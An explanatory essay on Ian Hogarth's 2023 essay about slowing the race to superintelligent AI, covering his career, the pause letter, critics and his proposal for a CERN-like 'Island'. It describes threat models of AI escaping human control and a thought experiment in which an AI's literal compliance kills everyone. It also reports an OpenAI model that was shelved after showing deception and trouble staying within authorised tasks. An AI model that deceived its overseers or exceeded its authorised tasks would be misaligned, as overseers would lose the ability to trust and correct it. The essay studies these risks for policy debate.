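# Ian Hogarth's 2023 essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI"

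## Who is Ian Hogarth, and what was happening in AI when the essay appeared?

"We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, was a Financial Times magazine cover story in April 2023. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself and could transform the world. His central claim was that companies were racing to build one although nobody knew how to control it. Two months later, the British government made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, set up to research the safety of foundation models. These are general-purpose AI models trained on very large datasets and adaptable to many tasks.

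By 2023, Hogarth had been investing in AI companies for nine years and writing about the politics of AI for five. Some of the essay's concerns appear in that earlier writing.

### Songkick, Plural and the investments

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where in 2004, according to his own biography, he built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, was a much smaller field then, and he did not stay in it. He spent a year in Beijing learning Mandarin and in 2007 co-founded Songkick, a service that helps music fans find concerts.

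Songkick grew to 12 million monthly visitors but came into conflict with Ticketmaster, the dominant ticket seller. In *Ian Hogarth*, on the website of his venture fund Plural, Hogarth writes that Songkick sued Ticketmaster for anticompetitive behaviour and that Ticketmaster settled for $130 million two weeks before the trial. Ticketmaster also agreed to pay a $10 million criminal penalty for computer intrusion and fraud against Songkick. Hogarth's experience of what a dominant company can do to a small one may partly explain why he later wrote so much about the power of Google and its peers.

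From 2014 Hogarth invested in start-ups, more than 50 of which apply machine learning to some industry. Many had a narrow purpose. Kheiron Medical works in health care, Helsing in defence and Cleo in personal finance, and the Canadian firm Avidbots makes robots that clean industrial floors. He told the start-up news site Sifted that he looked for technical expertise and a knowledge of market dynamics. He also invested in Anthropic, which builds large language models and whose founders were working on AI in general rather than on one use of it. In 2021 he co-founded Plural, a fund for very young companies, where he led investments in a fusion power firm and in a company whose software detects harmful online content.

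### AGI, AGI labs and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, set the bar at systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task" in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Matching the best mathematician and the best lawyer is much harder than matching an ordinary person.

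An AGI lab is a company whose stated aim is to build AGI, whether or not it is close to doing so. The usual examples in 2023 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a model by showing it examples, or rewarding it for good results, and adjusting it until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model can therefore score well for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a situation the training did not cover. This is a nuisance in a program that sorts photographs. The worry about AGI is that the same fault would be very hard to notice or undo in a system able to plan and act as well as people can. AI safety is a wider term that also covers the harm people do by misusing a system that works as designed.

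### "AI Nationalism"

In June 2018, Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism*, a long post on his website, that progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics. He expected machine learning to create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested most effectively might end up the strongest economically. It would also bring new means of war, from cyberattacks to autonomous weapons. He thought its deepest effect might be to speed up science, for example by letting a state with a lead in AI build the first viable fusion reactor. He reasoned that no government could ignore such large advantages, so governments would fund research, favour their own companies and block foreign takeovers.

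Some of this was already happening. China had a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, France had announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and the United States had just stopped the $117 billion takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Hogarth called the result an arms race, mostly in the figurative sense of a competition in which each actor's gains depend partly on its strength relative to the others.

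Hogarth's next point, the most important one for the later essay, was that governments could speed up AI development. In 2018 states were still spending little. Britain was planning roughly £500 million of public money over a number of years, while the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, by a McKinsey estimate that Hogarth cites. But states can move fast once they start. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. If governments came to see AI in the same way, Hogarth thought, investment could grow by a factor of 10 to 100, and the time left before AGI would shrink. He concluded that research on reducing the risks needed money at once.

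Most of the post, though, is about countries that would lose the race. The seven leading companies were all American or Chinese and paid little tax outside their home markets. Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who feared that other countries would come to depend economically on whichever power supplied their AI. When the investor Matt Clifford recommended the post in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, he highlighted this idea of "AI client states".

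Hogarth's main example was Britain. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that he called arguably the most important AI lab in the world, for £400 million in 2014. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it might still reverse it. He acknowledged that to stay independent, DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars in the four years after 2014, when few investors put that much into companies without revenue.

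In the long run, Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language. A non-profit world organisation, governed in the interests of all countries, would look after it. He described this organisation as a cross between Wikipedia and the UN, and thought OpenAI, then a non-profit, had taken a step in this direction. He also wanted DeepMind and OpenAI to lead something like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

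Hogarth predicted that national AI strategies would speed up the race and called nationalism a dangerous path, but he also asked Britain for a more expansive national AI strategy. The post does not really resolve this tension. He defended his position by saying that the world is more likely to end up sharing AI if countries like Britain, Canada and South Korea are strong than if two superpowers run it. That may be right, but he states it as a belief and doesn't explain how it would happen. The Baruch Plan is not an encouraging precedent either, since the Soviet Union rejected it and built its own bomb.

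New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2019) cited the idea of AI nationalism within a year of Hogarth's 2018 post, alongside the national strategies of Canada, France and India. Of the post's concerns, the race to develop AI returns most plainly in the 2023 essay, although the competitors are now companies rather than states. The essay also returns to the search for an institution that could take over from the competitors, with the Island, Hogarth's proposal for developing God-like AI under a special regime centred on safety. The 2018 post mostly lacks the fear that the AI itself might escape control. It treats AI as a source of power, and the danger as a matter of who holds it.

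### The State of AI Report

That fear is easier to find in the State of AI Report, which Hogarth wrote every year from 2018 with Nathan Benaich, the head of the venture firm Air Street Capital. The report is a long, free slide deck on research, talent, industry and politics. It includes some statistics, such as the number of AI companies worth over a billion dollars (182 in 2021) and the amount invested in them, but much of it is material the two men selected, and they call it a compilation of the most interesting things they have seen. They also make forecasts and grade them a year later. In 2021 they marked themselves right about DeepMind's breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins and wrong about how much money defence start-ups would raise.

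The 2021 *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) counted fewer than 100 people working on long-term alignment across seven leading organisations, including academic groups as well as companies. The count excludes safety work on nearer-term problems. The executive summary gives a lower figure, fewer than 50 people working full-time on AI safety at the major labs, probably because it leaves out the academics. These are an investor team's own tallies, and others might define the field differently, but it would be small under any reasonable definition.

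The slides around the count explain why the two thought it mattered. One presents a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate was that by 2052 somebody would be able and willing to train an AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Another reports that 68% of 524 machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, although very few people were working on it.

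The same edition partly answers Hogarth's old question about DeepMind. The lab's founders had been negotiating with Google for a non-profit structure, reportedly because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google had reportedly refused. Hogarth and Benaich also introduced Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded, as a possible "third pole" of AGI research.

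A year later, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) put the number of safety researchers at large labs at about 300 and compared it with "under 100" the year before. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the 2021 figure covered only long-term alignment, while the 2022 figure used the broader term "safety". The 2022 report came out in October, a month before ChatGPT, and was the first edition with a section on AI safety.

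### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gave the public its first easy access to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Fortune (2023) reported that within months it had drawn billions of dollars of investment into AI and divided experts over what would follow. Other companies rushed to release their own products. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that could hold a conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents.

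Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make these systems possible, thought the change in the companies mattered as much as the change in the technology. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that commercial competition had increased tenfold and that companies could now get ahead by being less cautious. He suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation that would bind everyone equally.

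Hogarth was explaining why he had signed the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They wanted the labs and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, which outside auditors would check. They argued that labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. AI research in general and the use of existing products could continue.

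The letter is dated 22 March and became widely known a week later, with about 1,100 names on it. Some of the early names were fake. The total eventually passed 31,000. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got most of the press coverage, but the Future of Life Institute's published list also included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and three research scientists from DeepMind, one of the labs that would have had to stop.

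Critics responded immediately, including several researchers whose work the letter cites. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethics team, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute proposed to go by the amount of computation used in training, which answers this objection fairly well. Computation is a rough guide to a model's power, but an inspector could check it.

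Her deeper objection was that the letter's focus on future machines drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. She and her co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about language models, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, made this case in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which blamed the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both kinds of risk deserve to be taken seriously. That is true, but it does not settle which should come first when politicians have time for only one. Bengio signed the letter but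 gave more weight than many other signatories to people whom AI was already harming.

It was also unclear whether a six-month pause could achieve anything. The institute conceded that its wider programme of regulators, audits and liability rules would take longer, and Bengio said there was only a slim hope that the companies would slow down. Both still thought the letter was worth writing to get the public and governments to pay attention.

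In a paper on AI published on 29 March, the day the letter made the news, the British government was still promising to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Hogarth's essay appeared two weeks later.

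## What does the essay argue, and how was it received?

Hogarth describes asking a machine-learning researcher how far away AGI was. The researcher quickly replied, "It's possible from now onwards." The Indian investment firm Marcellus reproduces the exchange in its summary of the essay, *We must slow down the race to god like AI*. When Hogarth asked why he wasn't warning people, the researcher seemed troubled by the responsibility but "pulled along by the rapidity of progress". Hogarth thought of his four-year-old son, and his shock turned to anger that a few private companies could make decisions for everyone on Earth. Al-Sibai's article for the technology news site Futurism, *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, quotes this part at length.

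Without the story, the argument has four premises:

1. AGI could arrive soon, and nobody can predict when.
2. An AI far more capable than people could escape their control and might even destroy humanity.
3. Companies are competing to build such an AI without knowing how to make it safe.
4. A few private companies should not make this choice for everyone without democratic oversight, which they lacked in 2023.

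Hogarth concludes that governments should step in and slow the race. His moral argument, that private companies shouldn't decide alone, is the easiest to accept. It depends only on AI greatly changing everyone's life, so it would apply even to a perfectly safe AI that took most people's jobs. But by itself it supports oversight, which might not lead to a slowdown. The case for slowing down depends on his claims about timing and danger.

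### How soon, and how dangerous?

One researcher's opinion is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and Hogarth acknowledged that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. But his argument could hold even if the researcher is wrong, because it depends on whether AGI arrives before anyone learns to control it. Nobody in 2023 had a good estimate of how long AGI or alignment would take. If solving alignment takes 20 years, AGI would be extremely dangerous in 10 years but might be manageable in 50.

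Hogarth had better evidence in the growth of computing power. The computation used to train AI models had increased by a factor of 100 million in ten years, and models had gone from recognising everyday images to passing the bar exam. He repeated the figure to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 and said that computation might grow by up to another factor of a million within a decade. He also said that if he had to choose, he would call AI underhyped rather than overhyped, because exponential growth always takes people by surprise (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). This growth helps explain why AI was improving so fast, since developers could buy more computation, the main input, but it doesn't show how much computation AGI requires.

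Hogarth thought the acronym AGI did not convey how much was at stake, so he called the technology God-like AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) defended the choice in *AI 8 people can do reasonable things*, an issue of his AI newsletter. He argued that people who hear "AGI" imagine a digital human with a few modest advantages and relax. He thought "superintelligence" was a little better but left people asking how super it would really be.

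Calling AGI "God-like AI" also skips a step. The researcher was talking about AGI, which Hogarth took to include the ability to produce new scientific knowledge. To become God-like AI, a system would have to improve far beyond the human level, and Hogarth expected that somebody would eventually work out how to take people out of the learning process. This is plausible, since an AI that can do any human task can do AI research, but the researcher's "from now onwards" doesn't tell us how quickly it would happen.

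To illustrate the danger, Hogarth borrowed an example from Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, specifying that by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The AI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone slowly dies. The people in the example are careful and the AI does what they ask, but they fail to list everything they care about. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, quoted the example when it picked out the essay.

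The blogger kai1527427, who had a stake in an AI start-up, objected in *Artificial Intelligence* that the UN would first have to connect the computer to machinery that could make the chemicals, and that whoever switched it on would be responsible for the consequences. The second point may be legally correct, but holding someone responsible would be little use if everyone were dead. The first point is stronger, because an AI without access to the physical world can do less harm. However, Hogarth's evidence suggested that companies were rushing to give AI more access.

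### A race without oversight

In March 2023 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, publicly asked whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy when nobody understood how they worked. Days later, OpenAI announced it had connected GPT-4 to a wide range of tools, including Slack and Zapier. Hogarth found this striking, and it suggests that even the person in charge of alignment at a leading lab could do little to slow the lab down.

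Hogarth made a similar point about Anthropic, in which he held a small stake. In 2021, 42% of its team worked on alignment, but he thought it was locked in the same race as OpenAI and DeepMind. Marcellus compared Hogarth's reasoning to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. An AI lab that speeds up keeps most of the reward but shares the danger with everyone else. If it slows down alone, it loses its lead, and most of the danger remains because its competitors continue.

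The race would be as bad as Hogarth feared only if competition made labs less careful, and it doesn't always do so. Customers avoid products that leak data or give absurd answers, so labs have a commercial reason to fix those faults. They have much less reason to look for a fault that would only appear in a far more capable system. A speaker has since raised the same worry in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), describing companies that each felt compelled to move faster because their competitors were doing so, and calling for a moratorium and an international agreement.

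Hogarth also wrote that the labs had "no oversight". This was close to true in 2023. General laws, such as those on data protection, applied to the labs, but companies were mostly responsible for testing their own new models for dangerous abilities. Hogarth told the Lords committee that OpenAI had made an earnest effort to assess GPT-4 before releasing it, but that it was not tenable for companies to go on "marking their own homework".

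State laws mean this premise needs revising by the end of 2026. The Paypers, a payments news site, summarised the main ones in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

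Elected legislatures now have some say, and outside auditors will soon check some of the companies' work. But these duties mostly concern disclosure. A company that has published its framework and passed its audit does not need anyone's permission to train a more powerful model, which was the decision Hogarth was angry about. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the threshold.

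OpenAI's recent decision to shelve a model is harder to interpret. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. One would not expect a lab to give up a release for safety reasons from Hogarth's picture of companies "running towards a finish line", so the episode is good evidence that labs can sometimes restrain themselves. It doesn't show that anyone else can restrain them, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI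 #195* (November 2026).

### What Hogarth asked people to do

Hogarth's requests were modest for such a large danger. He asked governments to hold hearings and question AI leaders, under oath, about when they expected to build God-like AI. He wanted governments to request a complete record of the security problems labs had found in testing, and evidence that the labs understood their own systems and had reason to be confident about alignment. He also wanted independent experts to cross-examine the leaders at the hearings. He asked lab employees to put the same questions to their own leaders. Finally, he wanted the labs to work together more closely or even merge, and pointed out that OpenAI had expressed a willingness to "merge and assist" in its charter.

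Most of this needed no new law, and the answers would have been useful whether or not AGI was near. An admission under oath by a lab's leaders that they had no method for controlling their future systems would have been a powerful argument for regulation. If they had produced a convincing method, Hogarth would have had much less to worry about. Employees are well placed to ask, because they know more than outsiders about what the tests found and labs can't easily replace them. But their salaries and shares depend on the company's success, and the researcher in Hogarth's story had found it hard to speak up.

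Hearings alone do not slow the race, so Hogarth also supported significant regulation and, more ambitiously, the Island. He expected the race to continue until a catastrophe, probably a major case of misuse, alerted the public and governments to the danger. This fits awkwardly with his main fear in the rest of the essay, an AI that nobody could control, because a misuse disaster might well lead to strict rules about who can use AI without slowing the race to build it.

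### An investor's warning

The essay was, at least briefly, the top story on the Financial Times website, according to Mowshowitz. He thought his regular readers would find little in it that was new to them, and called its suggestions standard and incremental. Longreads praised it as "insightful — but also terrifying", while Marcellus urged its own readers to read the whole thing. In June 2023 the editors of the magazine Asterisk listed the essay among the signs of a "vibe shift". When they began commissioning an issue on AI in January, they had expected to have to persuade most people to take the risk seriously at all, they wrote in Asterisk's *Why Worry?*

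Most of these responses are recommendations or summaries. Published replies that address Hogarth's argument in detail seem to be rare, and the one by kai1527427, written in 2023, appeared only two years later. Critics mostly disputed the general idea that AI is an existential threat, which Hogarth was one of many to advance.

Hogarth's job as an investor helped set him apart. TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023), which called the essay "viral", described his investments as a front-row seat. He told the magazine that spending time with the founders of AI companies had taught him things about where the world was heading that the public could not see, and that this made him uncomfortable. In the essay he said that he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race, although he would still back start-ups working on safety or on narrow uses of AI. People are usually more believable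 when they argue against their own financial interest. He also wrote that he understood why people wanted to believe in a superhuman intelligence that could cure cancer; his younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, had died of a brain tumour in 2015.

Hogarth's warning was not obviously against his own interest. He still owned shares in Anthropic and planned to invest in AI safety, a business that might profit from regulation. kai1527427 predicted that advocates of regulation would be among those who benefited from it. Asterisk's editors, who shared Hogarth's fears, thought it reasonable to ask how anyone could trust people who made their living by investing in AI or in protection from it.

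The Citizens, a campaign group, took this suspicion much further in October 2023, after Hogarth had gone into government. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) listed links between advisers to his Taskforce and technology companies, and argued that those links explained the interest in far-off risks. This method's weakness is clearest in the case of Yoshua Bengio. The group counted $10 million in Google grants to his institute against him, although he had signed the pause letter, which was aimed at Google's lab among others. A financial link is a good reason to check what someone says, and readers could check Hogarth's claims about the growth in computation or the state of the law for themselves. The main thing they had to take on trust was the conversation with the unnamed researcher, and his argument does not depend on it.

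### Is "God-like AI" hype?

A more general complaint is that talk of God-like AI is free advertising. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, observes that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this is not a coincidence. If AI might destroy the world, he argues, the companies that make it become humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and a few people in charge.

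*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways companies can benefit from talk of extinction. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors. It also gives executives a leading part in debates about regulation, and lets them call for strict rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell today. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that both the promise of salvation and the threat of apocalypse make AGI look urgent and unavoidable, whether or not it is technically feasible.

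Some of this is surely right about some companies, but it fits Hogarth badly. He was not seeking "minimal regulation", since he asked for significant regulation and hearings under oath. Nor did he treat AGI as unavoidable, since he wrote that people were not powerless to slow the race. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, O'Sullivan complains that society seems to have let "a small group of technologists" determine its future. Hogarth was angry about nearly the same thing. The two men disagree about whether superintelligence is a real danger, and the fact that a company profits from a belief doesn't show whether the belief is true. AI has also become far more capable since 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

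The objection is stronger if the companies want regulation that hurts their smaller rivals more than it hurts them. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, told the Communications and Digital Committee that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", because large technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed and avoid disruption. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which released its models openly, complained at the same hearing that the focus on an arms race for ever larger models overlooked small developers who were adapting open ones. Brooks also had a commercial interest. So far the American state laws do not look much like capture. New York's publication and reporting duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which includes OpenAI but exempts start-ups.

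The word "God-like" is harder to defend than the argument. kai1527427 feared that it would drive religious people out of the debate and encourage superstition among others, and doubted that anyone could define such an AI well enough to outlaw it. There is no evidence that the term drove religious people away, but the point about definition is good. The phrase was probably a good choice for a magazine cover, but regulators would do better to use revenue or computation, since nobody can measure whether a system is God-like.

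### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, a column published in The Observer two months after Hogarth's essay, Kenan Malik (2023) argued that fantasy fears about AI obscure the ways in which people already abuse it. He cited the case of Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested in November 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A facial recognition system had wrongly matched him, and he spent six days in jail. An editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, similarly demanded an end to talk of a future doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* uses the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems.

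Hogarth answered that the two concerns are "not mutually exclusive". His essay describes two paths to disaster, one of which was already harming specific groups of people, and cites Timnit Gebru. It gives much more attention to the other path, which could affect all life on Earth. Someone who thinks extinction is even slightly likely can defend that emphasis, because so much would be lost. But Hogarth's answer, like Tegmark's to critics of the pause letter, does not address the problem of limited attention.

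*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) noted that critics had mostly made this claim in opinion pieces and on social media, and that scholars had seldom examined it. Hoes and Gilardi then tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harm. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

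This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but governments may be different. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. O'Sullivan thinks the damage occurs in these areas. He contrasts the government taskforces on frontier AI with the weak protection for an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

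How much the two concerns compete depends on the remedy. Hearings under oath could have covered bias and surveillance as easily as extinction, and whistleblower protection helps employees who discover either kind of problem. But safety audits of the largest AI developers would not have kept Reid out of jail. He needed rules on how the police use facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* sensibly treats long-term risks as serious but rejects AGI as the sole focus, because highly capable models already need governing. Hogarth moved some way towards this view in September 2023, when he told TIME that his Taskforce would prioritise near-term risks, although his examples were cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens rather than wrongful arrests.

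## What is the Island proposal, and could it work?

The Island was Hogarth's idea for ending the race to God-like AI, while most of his other requests were ways of slowing it. The people trying to build God-like AI would stop competing and work together under a special regime centred on safety. In the essay's closing passage, reproduced in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he supports "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation". The think tank Chatham House describes his aim as an international institution that would make AI research safer by doing it in a controlled, centralised environment without a profit motive.

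Under the Island proposal, a single non-profit institution, formed from the existing labs, would build God-like AI. These accounts don't specify how isolated the work would be, what the law would forbid elsewhere, or what tests a system would have to pass before release. The name suggests a lot of isolation, and the plan would achieve little if other companies could carry on as before.

Six months after the essay, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out rules for a very similar institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which cites Hogarth's essay. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computation. It would occupy one of the most secure sites on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet, and its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and the threat of prison for leaking secrets.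 MAGIC would release systems only once it judged them safe. Companies outside could still build narrow AI, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud. These details are not Hogarth's, but they give a good idea of what an Island would involve.

### The comparison with Cern

Cern is the intergovernmental physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. European governments founded it in 1954 to do research on a scale none of them could afford alone. It is a natural model for someone worried about commercial pressure, because it has no shareholders and has done first-rate science for 70 years.

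But Cern never needed a ban, because its collider is so expensive that no one else has built one, whereas several AI companies already have the computers they need. Cern's members are European states and Israel, so it has not had to get the United States and China to work as partners either. An Island would also have to keep secrets, because Hogarth thinks the technology could destroy humanity. Philipp Slusallek, a German AI researcher, also calls for a "CERN for AI", but he wants data and knowledge to flow freely between the collaborators, as the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* describes.

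### How a single developer would end the race

In a race, a lab that spends an extra year on testing loses its lead. If all the leading researchers work for one institution, the extra year only delays their work, and they can stop altogether when a test goes badly.

The Island works only while nobody outside it is building a rival system, because otherwise its staff are back in the race. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the ban on outside development. The shared laboratory helps mainly by making that ban easier to accept, because governments that give up their own projects get a share of the results.

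*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that the politically realistic version of the idea, a new public laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, would do little for safety. It argues that a pause combined with a merger of the leading labs, which is what Hogarth asked for, would help but is unrealistic because the labs' chief executives have too much ego.

Lab leaders may be a little more willing than the post assumes. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world agreed to one. He replied "I think so", and said he had always dreamed that the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). That condition would be hard to meet, though, because some of those companies are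 Chinese.

### Is it naive about geopolitics?

Sarah O'Connor criticized the Island proposal as geopolitically naive, and there is plenty of evidence to support her. Chatham House thinks it is arguably harder to start an international body now than it was after the Second World War. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. The closest precedent, the Baruch Plan that Hogarth had praised in 2018, failed.

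The best reply is in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). States can't be expected to act against their own interests, but no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

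Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are fully racing yet. China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. This argument is weaker than their first, because a government with a secret programme would also appear calm in public, and the United States could start fully racing at any time.

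The argument from self-interest also works only if governments believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experienced it. O'Connor's charge is therefore fair as a prediction about the next few years, but less convincing as a claim that rival states could never agree.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who favours a "CERN for AI", thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). Any plan would have to deal with the states' fear of each other, which can wreck an agreement that both want.

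### Two states and an inspector

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to race to build God-like AI or hold back. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both states like joint restraint best, so neither wants to cheat a partner it trusts. But a state that holds back while the other races gets nothing. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each state thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, both will race, even though both would have preferred a deal.

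Now suppose inspectors have a 75% chance of finding a secret project early enough for the other state to start racing too, in which case both states end up with 4. On average, holding back against a cheat is then worth 3 instead of 0, and cheating an honest partner is worth 5 instead of 8. A does better by holding back whenever *p* is above one-sixth.

The two states now need much less trust, even though the inspectors miss a quarter of the cheats and don't make anybody more honest. Inspection can even restrain a state that would rather win than share. If winning alone is worth 12 instead of 8, A will race whatever it believes about B when there are no inspectors. With inspectors, A holds back as long as it thinks B is more than 20% likely to do the same.

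The Island proposal depends heavily on inspectors discovering projects early. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, they might discover a project only when it is too late to respond.

### Could anyone find a secret project?

Inspectors would probably look for computers, because algorithms and data are easy to hide but training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough of them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring cloud-computing companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Over time, MAGIC's members would also track the chips and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join.

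The limit was very strict even in 2023. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the limit would have forbidden anyone outside MAGIC to train a model with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Violations are therefore easier to detect now than they will be later, and an Island would give researchers time to solve alignment but would not keep the world safe permanently.

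Inspectorates also take a long time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was founded in 1957 but gained its strongest inspection powers only in 1997. Britain's AISI, which tests AI models, has no regulatory power and does not learn how companies train the best ones, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An inspectorate for an Island would need far more access than AISI has, including in countries that did not want it there.

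A rival could also steal a model instead of building one. Companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help, according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). This is an argument for the Island, which governments would guard, although spies would also know where to find the models.

### Could anyone prove that a system is safe?

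MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than the best of 2023 and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would move on to slightly stronger models; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind.

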